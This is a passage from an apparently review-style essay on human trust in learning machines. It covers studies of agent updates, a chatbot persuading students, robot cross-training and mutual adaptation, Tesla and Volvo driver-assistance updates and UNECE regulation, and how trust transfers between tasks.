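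A developer can also announce an update. Solomon and colleagues cite Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, who found that merely notifying people of an update could help repair trust after failures. They also cite Wang and Yin, who found that people's impressions of a model's accuracy and consistency change when an update changes its explanations. But people can't tell from a notice or a new explanation whether the new version is better.

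Solomon and colleagues tested whether people could tell from demonstrations if an agent had improved or got worse. They recruited 308 people online and kept 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. After playing three practice games themselves, participants watched an agent move around a grid and collect coloured balls on its way to a goal. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step.

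In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent play a board and corrected any move she would have made differently. The program then chose a new policy, the one that best matched her corrections so far, from a set the researchers had trained in advance. The agent therefore changed in response to her feedback without learning anything new. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

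A control group of 69 people read only a notice of the update, and the program adopted the new policy automatically. The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. Of these, 62 saw the board they had just corrected, 76 saw a random board, and 73 saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The choice of board mattered most for harmful updates. People who saw the board with the greatest difference chose the policy with the better average over 18 boards 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for people who saw the corrected board again. The second group therefore accepted most of the harmful updates.

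Replaying the corrected board can mislead people because the program picks the new policy to fit corrections from boards like that one. Suppose a participant corrects the agent for crossing lava, and the program switches to a policy that never crosses lava. The agent does better on that board, but on another, where three blue balls lie beyond a single lava tile, it gives up 12 points to avoid losing 3. A display chosen to show the greatest difference between the old and new policies could reveal this.

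The replay was better for judging the corrected board itself. When an update improved the agent, replay viewers made the right choice for that board 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for people who saw the greatest difference. People who saw the replay also rated their display higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A developer who asked users which display they preferred might therefore choose the one that hides harmful updates.

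Accepting every update would have been a reasonable strategy, because 65 percent of updates in the control group raised the agent's average score. Even so, people who saw the greatest difference ended with better agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 8.11 in the control group. In a final game, where the score determined a bonus, participants could play themselves or let the agent play. The greatest-difference group delegated most often, but only its comparison with the random-board group was statistically clear. It was also the only group in which people who delegated had better agents than people who didn't, which suggests better calibration.

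Solomon and colleagues used the exact scoring rule to choose the most revealing board, but few developers know what a user values that precisely. Their statistical tests also appear to treat each choice as independent, although each person made several. The principle could still help where developers can list the cases on which two versions disagree. A useful display for the accountant would show the invoices that her old agent would have flagged but the new one lets through.

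### Relying on an adviser that is always wrong

People can keep following a chatbot that has never been right if nobody tells them the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of the questions with a chatbot for about a minute each. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

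In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer. In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback after each conversation, and in the second, 128 students got none. In both, the last conversation was about a question the student was unsure of. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have conversations or see only one-line hints. The last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so any student who switched ended up with a wrong answer.

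The table gives the share of students whom the chatbot persuaded in the last conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Last question | Right four times before | Wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Student unsure | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Student unsure | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Student confident and correct | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | Student confident and correct | 38% | 48% |

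Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference in either experiment. Even with feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61 percent of the unsure students. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

The students in the second experiment had some awareness of the problem. When asked to rate how often the chatbot had been wrong, from 1 to 7, they averaged 3.0 for the one that was always right and 4.0 for the one that was always wrong. This suspicion was too weak to change what they did. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected students to start out wary and become more trusting as the chatbot proved reliable.

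Conversation made the chatbot more persuasive. Across the third experiment, it persuaded 42 percent of students in conversation, while one-line hints that gave only an answer persuaded 17 percent. When students received feedback and all the earlier hints had been wrong, they followed the hints only 6 percent of the time. A fluent argument may therefore distract people from a bad record. However, the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and an ordinary assistant that makes mistakes might argue less when a user objects.

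Knowing the subject can partly make up for a lack of feedback. In the first two experiments, the first conversation was about a question the student felt sure of. In that conversation, the chatbot persuaded 84 percent of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) describes a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones before they received any feedback. Over 21 cases, their trust declined or stayed fairly stable, depending on which series of cases they saw. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and on questions that students in the first two experiments were unsure about, the chatbot was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was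 wrong.

A good record can make people more likely to follow a machine's mistakes after it gets worse. In the third experiment, the chatbot gave four right answers and then a wrong one, much like a reliable machine after a bad update. When feedback had confirmed its earlier answers, 67 percent of students gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38 percent without that feedback. In a fourth experiment, a good record increased reliance on chatbots more than on human advisers. A chatbot that became less accurate after months of good service might therefore mislead people more easily than a colleague who started making mistakes.

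## A person and a robot that learn together by swapping roles

People can come to trust a learning machine more if they train with it by swapping roles. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013), people and an industrial robot practised a drilling job together, taking turns at each other's roles. These people later gave the robot higher ratings for trustworthiness than people who had trained it by marking its actions as good or bad. This is the strongest experimental evidence that a learning teammate can gain trust.

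Cross-training comes from human teams, whose members learn each other's jobs, ideally by doing them, so that each can anticipate what the others need. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists it as one of the three main types of team training, along with procedural and adaptive training. Nikolaidis and Shah cite a finding that human teams with similar mental models outperform teams whose models are more accurate but less alike. A robot that has learned from experts may therefore be a poor partner for someone who works differently.

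### What the robot learns in each role

In the experiment, the person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people liked to place all the screws before any drilling, while others wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was placed.

The robot stored the probability of each move the person might make next, given the state of the workbench and the robot's own action. It also stored a reward for each action it could take in each state, and these rewards represented what the person wanted. It calculated its policy from the probabilities and rewards.

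Training alternated between two phases. In the forward phase, the person placed screws and the robot drilled, as in the real job. The robot counted the person's moves and updated its probabilities as in the Bayesian model of how people revise their expectations of a machine. It treated the designer's starting probability as a set number of observations. In the rotation phase, they swapped roles. Each time the person drilled, the robot added a fixed amount, r, to the reward for that action in that state.

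Suppose a woman wants each screw drilled as soon as she places it, but the robot's starting policy is to wait until all three are in. She places the left screw, the robot waits, and she places the next one in the middle. If the designer gave the middle and right positions equal odds, and those starting odds count as four observations, the estimated probability that she places the middle screw next rises from 50 percent to (4 × 0.5 + 1)/5, or 60 percent. Then they swap roles, and she drills the left screw at once. If the reward was 5 for waiting and 0 for drilling, and r is 10, the reward for drilling rises to 10. The robot also counts rewards from later steps, but if those are equal for both actions, it will drill immediately next time.

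The person learns too. When the robot takes her role, it picks each position at random according to its probabilities, so its choices show her its current estimate of her habits. If it often puts the second screw on the right, she can see that the estimate is still wrong.

### Swapping roles compared with giving rewards

Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people from MIT and asked them to describe, aloud and in writing, how they preferred to do the job. They then gave each person's robot a starting policy that clearly conflicted with that preference. They randomly assigned people to two groups. One group swapped roles with a virtual robot. The other group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted the policy to increase those ratings. Everyone then did the job with a real robot arm that used the policy from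 their training.

| Measure | Swapping roles | Giving rewards | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the robot's drilling actions | 96% | 75% | < 0.01 |
| Trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time (1–5) | 3.84 | 2.82 | < 0.01 |
| Abbie is trustworthy (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.00 | < 0.01 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s | 0.02 |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s | 0.04 |
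| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s | 0.04 |

The researchers measured agreement between the two mental models by asking people after training what the robot should do at each stage and comparing their answers with its policy. The robot also ended up less uncertain about the person's next move with role swapping (p = 0.04), though that comparison covers only the 28 people who kept the same preference throughout. The other eight changed theirs during training, so some of the agreement may have come from people adjusting to the robot.

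The waiting times come from 20 people who all preferred to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one. The paper reports that role swapping cut waiting time by 41 percent, but its figures show a cut of 29 percent. The researchers suggest that people who had swapped roles trusted Abbie more and so felt more confident about moving while it moved. Some people in the reward group stood back from the moving arm, which fits this explanation. But people also waited because Abbie had learned the wrong preference, so the waiting times partly measure how well it had learned.

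The trust ratings have the same problem. Abbie did what people wanted more often after role swapping, and they may have trusted it for that reason alone. The researchers could have tested this by programming another robot with each person's written preference and skipping the training. If people trusted that robot just as much, the benefit would come from the robot doing what they wanted, and role swapping would be only one way to achieve that. The experiment also had no group with a robot that never learned, though a robot stuck with a policy chosen to conflict with the person's wishes would have been an unfair comparison.

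Role swapping took slightly longer than giving rewards. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, acknowledge that complex tasks would need many rounds, which people could find tedious. As an alternative, they grouped people by the few strategies that most of them follow, so that a robot could identify a new person's type during the task. This saves time, but the person no longer practises the robot's role or sees the robot practise theirs.

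### A robot that leads or gives way

A cross-trained robot learns to do what the person wants even if there is a better way. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot does better facing the door, because its forward sensor can detect the doorway, but the person may not know this and may turn the table the other way. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

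In the researchers' mutual adaptation model, the robot estimates α, the probability that the person will switch to the robot's plan after seeing it. The robot starts by following its own plan and watches how the person responds. It multiplies the probability it assigns to each possible value of α by α if the person switches, or by 1 − α if they don't. It then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1.

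Suppose the robot initially treats 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely values of α. If the person holds out once, the probability that α is 0 doubles from 20 to 40 percent, and the robot's average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the person switches, the average rises to 0.75. The robot keeps pushing for its own way as long as the chance of a better result is worth the delay, and otherwise yields to the person.

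Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 69 people, who chose directions by clicking buttons and watched videos of the table turning. All of them had initially preferred the worse direction. Fifty-seven percent of those who worked with the mutually adaptive robot ended up turning the table the better way, compared with 26 percent of those who had cross-trained with the robot (p = 0.036). People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave way (p = 0.048), and no less trustworthy than the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. The advantage over the robot that never gave way is barely significant and is based on a single questionnaire item.

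A pilot version of this learning used only the person's latest move, and in 23 percent of cases the person and the robot kept switching sides, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. Some participants were strongly dissatisfied. A version that used the last three moves matched people's behaviour better.

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), 51 people used a joystick to direct a real robot arm towards one of two bottles. The researchers asked each person which bottle they wanted, then made the other one the better goal. Only the arm could move anything, so a robot built purely for performance would have ignored the joystick, and the researchers had to penalize it for disagreeing with the person.

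The robot that always went for its own bottle performed best by design, but people trusted it less than the mutually adaptive robot (p = 0.010). The adaptive robot's average trust rating was 3.94 out of 5, not significantly different from the rating for a robot that always followed the person. The adaptive robot also performed better than the one that always followed, because nine of its 16 partners were steering towards the better bottle by the final trial.

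These results give only limited support to the claim that a robot can earn trust by yielding, with little loss in performance. The better bottle scored 11 instead of 10, and people could not see why it was preferable. To them, the robot that never yielded was simply disobeying. The researchers also describe warning people that the robot had "a mind of its own" only in the two conditions where it adapted, so people with the unyielding robot may have been less prepared for its disobedience.

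### When people learn that the robot will yield

A robot that yields to people can increase their trust in it without making them more willing to follow it. Nikolaidis and colleagues had 43 people carry the table repeatedly. Those who refused to switch in the first half trusted the robot more afterwards (p < 0.001), but only 13 percent of them switched in the second half. They had also become more confident in their own way of doing the job.

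In a further experiment, 58 people carried the table with the robot and then met it in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to step aside. Of the people who had refused to give way to the robot when carrying the table, 79 percent refused again in the hallway. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." These participants had an accurate mental model of the robot and used it to get their own way.

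Drivers did much the same in a simulator study, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026). Thirty people drove while an automated car tried to merge into their lane, 20 times with each of three controllers. One controller yielded predictably, another was deliberately unpredictable so that drivers would give way, and the third switched between these two behaviours. The switching controller became assertive when fewer than 60 percent of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

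Drivers increasingly took advantage of the car that yielded predictably, but they trusted it most. Its median trust rating was 5 out of 7, compared with 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. The switching car got drivers to give way about as well as the unpredictable one did, but drivers found it harder to anticipate than the predictable one (a median of 4, compared with 6). These drivers were competing with the car for space, so they may have reacted differently from people who share a goal with a robot. Still, the study suggests that adapting to people can reduce their trust if they can't tell what the machine will do next.

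### What made Abbie's learning predictable

Nikolaidis and Shah's participants watched the robot, Abbie, learn and took part in its learning before they worked beside the real arm. Abbie's policy then stayed fixed during the drilling, so people's mental models could not go out of date partway through, as they could after the Defense Science Board's joint rehearsals. The result supports letting a machine learn with its partner before a job, but it doesn't show that people would trust a machine that kept learning during one.

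Watching a machine learn and taking part in its learning are not enough to build trust. The students with the forgetful household robot did both, and the people who corrected the face detector thought they were doing both, but neither group's trust grew as a result. The reward group in the drilling experiment also watched and guided the robot's learning. Role swapping added a demonstration by each partner. The person showed the robot what she wanted by doing its job, and she saw what it had learned about her when it did hers.

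Swapping roles might also have exposed the accountant's problem. If her agent had taken her role before adopting its ten-euro rule and decided which flagged invoices to approve, it would have approved every invoice with a small difference. She could then have objected that she accepts small differences only when they are delivery charges. But this would work only if the practice invoices included small differences of other kinds.

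The University of Bamberg's *TRUST* project is investigating a related approach for robots that inspect products for faults. People use virtual reality to see and act from the robot's perspective, with the aim of building trust without creating too much of it. Comparing this training with full cross-training would show how much of the benefit comes from the person understanding the robot better, and how much from the robot understanding the person better.

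### Learning out of sight

The evidence on robots that adapt while they work is limited. Several of the studies listed in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of the field, had fewer than 20 participants.

One recent result suggests that people may value adaptation even when it happens without a separate training phase. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), a robot handed people objects while they worked on a craft project. Trust averaged 4.10 when a human operator controlled the robot and 3.54 when it followed a fixed policy (p = 0.002). People's impressions of the robot also improved significantly over the project's three stages when the operator was in control, but not with the fixed policy. The researchers think this was partly because the operator adapted to each person's way of working. However, the operator may have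 been better at handing things over from the start, so we can't attribute the difference in average trust to adaptation alone.

*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports a closer test. Nineteen people handled four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing fuel, while an agent chose which task to automate. Each person worked one session with an agent that followed fixed rules and another with an agent trained on data from earlier users. The trained agent either stayed unchanged during the session or kept training on the new person's data as they worked.

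During the sessions, people rated their trust in the frozen agent at an average of 3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the agent that kept learning and 3.04 for the rule-based one. In the questionnaires afterwards, however, they agreed more strongly that they could rely on the agent that kept learning (4.0) than on the frozen one (3.66), and found its next move slightly easier to identify. When asked directly whether they trusted each agent, they gave all three nearly the same score, between 3.33 and 3.42.

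Performance was also mixed. People working with the agent that kept learning missed or got wrong 18 percent of radio messages, compared with 26 percent for those with the frozen agent. But they failed to deal with 27 percent of system faults, compared with 16 percent, and reported a higher workload, at 65 out of 100 compared with 56. The researchers suggest that learning during the task may have made the agent less predictable and more tiring to work with. With only about ten people per learned agent, the differences in trust could easily be due to chance.

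Neither study varied whether people could see the learning. A direct test would start by cross-training everyone, so that all participants had the same reason to trust the robot. The robot would then keep learning during the job in two groups, but only one group would pause to swap roles before each new policy took effect. If trust lasted only in that group, developers would have good reason to add a short practice session to every update. If it lasted equally in both, the practice would probably be unnecessary as long as the robot kept doing the job correctly.

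## Driving automation changed by software updates

Many drivers already use partial driving automation, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Carmakers change how it behaves through software updates, which the car downloads or a dealer installs. The software can change overnight, between one drive and the next.

### Six months with a Tesla

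Mica Endsley is known for her research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. For *Autonomous driving systems* (Endsley, 2017), she drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experiences, including problems with the automation and assessments of her situation awareness.

Endsley reported mode confusion, in which a driver loses track of which functions are on. For example, a driver who thinks the car is steering when only cruise control is on may let it drift out of its lane. Endsley also found that modes interacted in ways she didn't expect, and she described problems with distraction and with forming a mental model of the system. Her situation awareness became more variable. She attributed some of the difficulty to the driver's job changing from continuous control to a series of separate commands, which involved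 more complex decisions.

One driver's record can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, though an expert may describe confusions that other drivers would miss. Endsley's summary of her findings mentions neither updates nor a change in trust, so it is evidence about learning to use automation in general. A diary could still help researchers study updates if the driver noted the software version beside each surprise. Otherwise it would be hard to tell whether the car had changed or had just encountered a new situation.

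### What changes for the driver

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) usually starts to brake 100 metres from stopped traffic. Its driver has learned to brake herself if the car hasn't slowed by 90 metres. An update then makes the car wait until 70 metres, to avoid braking for things that turn out not to matter. She can keep her old rule and brake needlessly every time, or learn to wait until 60 metres, which leaves her 1.5 seconds less to react when the car has not detected the traffic at all.

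An update can also change whether the driver decides on a lane change. In 2024 UNECE, the UN body behind international vehicle rules, published Regulation No 171 on driver assistance. It distinguishes manoeuvres the driver commands, those the car proposes and the driver confirms, and those the car starts itself. If an update moves a car from the second kind to the third, the driver no longer approves each lane change and has to notice a bad one in time to stop it.

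In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent people two Volvo S90s with a system called Pilot Assist. Its automatic steering used to cut out in some curves, in tunnels and at exits without lane lines, and drivers had to take over. After an update in June 2017, it kept steering through more of these places, so drivers had less reason to be ready there. Another update, in July 2018, strengthened the warning to hold the wheel. The icon turned from amber to red, and the tones became more urgent if the driver didn't respond.

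The dealer's paperwork confirmed the updates but gave little detail about what they changed. One of the researchers noticed the new steering behaviour on a test drive. In 2023, Volvo told the team that the updates had also let drivers steer more by hand before the automatic steering cut out. An ordinary owner would have had to discover these changes while driving.

Dikmen (2017) surveyed Tesla drivers and found that most checked several sources of information when an update arrived, although they often didn't read the manual. Their trust also rose with experience. Because Tesla was updating the cars during those years, the survey can't show how much of that rise came from familiarity rather than better software. Early Tesla owners were probably also more curious about updates than most drivers. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that many drivers misjudge their car's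 automation, so an update notice may describe a feature that drivers don't know they have.

Ordinary variation in how cars behave can also hide the effects of an update. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, tested three Model 3s on a highway and a closed track. The timing of alerts varied widely, and the cars did best on extreme curves but worst at the seemingly simpler task of detecting that they were leaving their lane. A driver who gets a late warning after an update therefore can't easily tell whether the update caused it. Bauchwitz and Cummings warned that updates could introduce hidden safety problems, but they designed their tests to compare cars and conditions rather than software versions.

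### Volvo drivers with three versions of the software

Partway through the study by Reagan and colleagues, the Volvos received two updates during routine maintenance that the researchers hadn't requested. This let them compare 29 drivers who took part before, between or after the updates. Each person drove one of the cars for four weeks. The researchers used video to measure how often drivers were distracted by tasks such as handling a phone, eating or using the car's screen. The table covers only the time when Pilot Assist was on.

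| Group | Updates installed | Hours of use, weeks 1–2 | Hours of use, weeks 3–4 | Time distracted, weeks 1–2 | Time distracted, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | None | 1.6 | 1.0 | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | First | 2.4 | 0.6 | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | Both | 18.0 | 7.9 | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Distraction more than tripled in groups A and B, although the software stayed the same throughout each group's trial. Reagan and colleagues interpret this as complacency, which grows as drivers become comfortable with the system. The AAA Foundation's *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* also found that drivers paid less attention on undemanding roads after about six weeks of practice with partial automation. If the Volvos had received an update after the second week, researchers could easily have blamed the update for the rise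 in distraction.

The figures for groups A and B also come from very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so 24.7 percent is about nine minutes of distraction. One driver eating on a long trip could account for much of it. The rise was statistically significant in group B but not in group A.

Drivers in Group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start. The updates may have contributed, but the researchers had also changed how they recruited and trained drivers. Group C's training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Group C also drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups.

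The clearest sign that an update changed behaviour is how long drivers kept both hands off the wheel. In the last two weeks, these episodes averaged 11.1 seconds for group A and 3.8 seconds for group C with Pilot Assist on. Volvo's representatives thought this fitted the stronger warnings and the greater freedom to steer by hand. But in the first two weeks, group C had its hands off the wheel 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for group A.

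These are measures of reliance, and the researchers only inferred trust from them. More importantly, each group contained different people, so nobody brought a mental model of the old version to the new one. Studies that ask the same drivers about their trust before and after an update are hard to find. Carmakers often release updates in stages, which would make such a study practical. Researchers could question drivers who are about to receive an update and drivers who will wait another month, then question both groups again before the second group gets it. Any growth in complacency over time should appear in both groups, so the difference between their changes in trust would be a fair estimate of the update's effect.

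The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated 43,781 Teslas. In *Investigation* (2017), the agency reported that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag fell by almost 40 percent after cars gained automatic steering, which some received through an update. Quality Control Systems, a research company, later obtained the data and found that mileage records were incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59 percent. Neither figure measures trust, and the company's result may not apply to the cars it excluded.

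### Crashes and recalls

Crash investigators have found misplaced trust in driving automation, but mostly without linking it to a software update. Two Tesla crashes, for example, bear on complacency in general. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) partly blames a May 2016 collision with a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, on the driver's inattention, which it attributes to overreliance on the automation. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles* discusses the board's findings on a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, and calls for rules on monitoring drivers' attention.

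Tesla's 2021 recall of 11,704 cars is a clearer case of an update causing problems. That October, a new version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which requires constant supervision despite its name, caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking in some cars. Tesla withdrew the version and fixed the fault with another update. The recall did not establish whether the drivers trusted later versions less.

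More often, carmakers use updates to fix safety problems. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse, and it sent them software with more warnings. NHTSA began examining the update in April 2024, after some updated cars had crashed, and noted that drivers could easily reverse part of the change. Installing new safeguards in every car therefore may not change how every driver uses it.

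NHTSA is also investigating whether FSD warns drivers soon enough when fog, glare or dust blinds its cameras. It opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, Tesla then updated the system that detects poor visibility, but NHTSA still had evidence that the system could fail to warn drivers in time. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, and that Tesla told regulators newer software would have prevented three of them.

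Even if Tesla is right about those three, fewer missed hazards don't guarantee better calibration. A driver who sees the car cope with light fog may rely on it more in thick fog. Outsiders can't easily check Tesla's claim. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

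The software can also change while investigators are studying it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and moved into the wrong lanes. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) cited 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and noted that Tesla had updated the software that week. Investigators then have to find out which version each car was running before they can say whether the problem remains.

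### What regulators require

Under UN rules, an update that changes how a car drives may need official approval. Regulation No 171 requires a carmaker to report every modification of a vehicle type to the authority that approved the type. The authority can extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. If a change is unlikely to cause appreciable harm, the authority can treat it as a revision of the paperwork.

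UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires that a vehicle's user be able to find out the purpose of an update, and any changes to the vehicle's functions, before it is downloaded and installed. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the installation succeeded, what changed and whether the manual is different. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*.

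A carmaker can meet this duty to make information available without checking that anyone has read or understood the notice. One notice can also cover a group of similar updates. A line such as "improved braking comfort" might name the changed function without telling the driver in the earlier example to expect braking at 70 metres. These duties apply to updates sent over the air, so they would not have covered the dealer-installed Volvo updates. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, also lists a requirement that the car can restore the previous version if an update fails. This doesn't entitle a driver to return to an old version that she found easier to predict.

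Regulation No 171 could produce some of the missing evidence. Carmakers must report to the authority at least once a year on how their driver assistance performs, and separate the results if the system changed significantly during the year. The reports include safety-critical events and how often the car had to respond because its driver ignored repeated warnings. If such responses became more frequent per kilometre after an update, that would suggest drivers had begun to rely on the system too much, but it would not explain why.

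These provisions come from the regulation's original text, which has since been amended (United Nations, 2025). Further changes were under discussion in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a May proposal to add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 regulations, including No 171. Better identification would help inspectors and crash investigators tell which software version a car was running. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes draft guidance that also covers how to notify users, but carmakers would not have to follow it.

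In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. A parallel technical regulation requires carmakers to document a case that the system is safe and to monitor it after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Passengers in these vehicles don't have to supervise the driving, so an outdated mental model is less dangerous to them than to a driver who must take over. Pedestrians and other drivers still have to predict what the vehicle will do.

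The United States endorsed the June rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. But the US does not approve vehicle types before sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. There appears to be no federal counterpart to Regulation No 156, so a carmaker can generally change how a car drives without getting the regulator's approval first.

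California goes further. A state law passed in 2022, which Land Line describes as effectively banning Tesla from marketing its cars as fully self-driving, also covers software updates. If an update adds a partial automation feature, the owner must receive a notice that names the feature and explains what it can and can't do. The law doesn't seem to require a notice for an update that only makes an existing feature brake later, because that doesn't add a feature.

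## Trust carried from one task to another

A driver who has seen her car park itself well may also let it merge into traffic, even if she has never seen it merge. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested when people extend trust like this in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. Participants watched a robot do household tasks and an automated car drive and park. Their trust carried over mainly to similar tasks, and more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones.

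### From one household task to another

The 32 participants, recruited on a university campus, were 24 years old on average. In a laboratory that resembled a studio apartment, they watched a Fetch, the type of robot that Ayub and colleagues' students taught, pick up objects or move around the room. For the driving experiment they wore a virtual reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated car. Each experiment had 12 tasks.

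Participants first sorted the tasks by category and difficulty into four groups of three. They usually classed picking up a bottle of soda as easy and picking up a lemon as hard. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to succeed at three test tasks. One test task had the same category and difficulty as the tasks they were about to watch, another differed only in difficulty, and the third differed only in category. Participants then watched two demonstrations, which either both succeeded or both failed, and rated their trust again. The failures were mild, such as missing the object or stopping short of the parking space.

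After the household demonstrations, trust in a test task differed from trust in the task participants had watched by 0.28 points if the two tasks were in the same category and by 1.78 points if they were in different categories (p < 0.00001). The driving experiment also produced a significant difference (p < 0.01). One participant trusted the robot with a can because "the shape of the can of chips is similar to the bottle of soda". Sorting the tasks beforehand may have strengthened this effect, since it encouraged people to think in categories and to give matching answers within each one.

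The demonstrations also changed ratings more for tasks in the same category as the one demonstrated. Ratings in the other category changed too, and Soh and colleagues took this as evidence that some trust transfers between categories, but the evidence is weak because they measured change as an absolute difference. If half the participants had raised their ratings by one point at random and the other half had lowered theirs by one, the average absolute change would still have been one point.

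Trust also carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. Among people who saw the car succeed, trust in an easier task ended up 1.25 points from trust in the task they had watched, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task (p < 0.001). Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for household tasks, although their text appears to print the two averages in reverse order. Distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but the difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The asymmetry makes sense, because a car that can reverse into a tight space can probably park in an empty lot, but parking in an empty lot is weaker evidence that it can handle a tight space.

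Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about trust in the robot. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks like those they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from the other category. A general questionnaire may therefore mostly measure how much people trust the machine to do what they last saw it do.

The encounters were brief and low-stakes, and participants never had to depend on the robot. Soh and colleagues also left open whether trust carries over to a new environment. Researchers who looked for that kind of transfer did not find it.

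### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues modelled trust as a function that gives each task its own level of trust. Similar tasks lie close together in the model, so a single success or failure changes trust most for nearby tasks. The simplest version uses a Gaussian process, a standard way to estimate an unknown function from a few observations:

f ~ GP(m(x), k(x, x′)), where k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))

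τ(x) = Φ(μ(x) / √(σ² + v(x)))

Here x and x′ are lists of numbers that describe two tasks, and f(x) is the person's estimate of the robot's ability at task x, on a scale with no upper or lower limit. Her average estimate before she has seen the robot do anything is m(x). The function k(x, x′) measures how similar the two tasks are, from 1 for identical tasks to almost 0 for unrelated ones. The matrix M sets how much each kind of difference between the tasks counts, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

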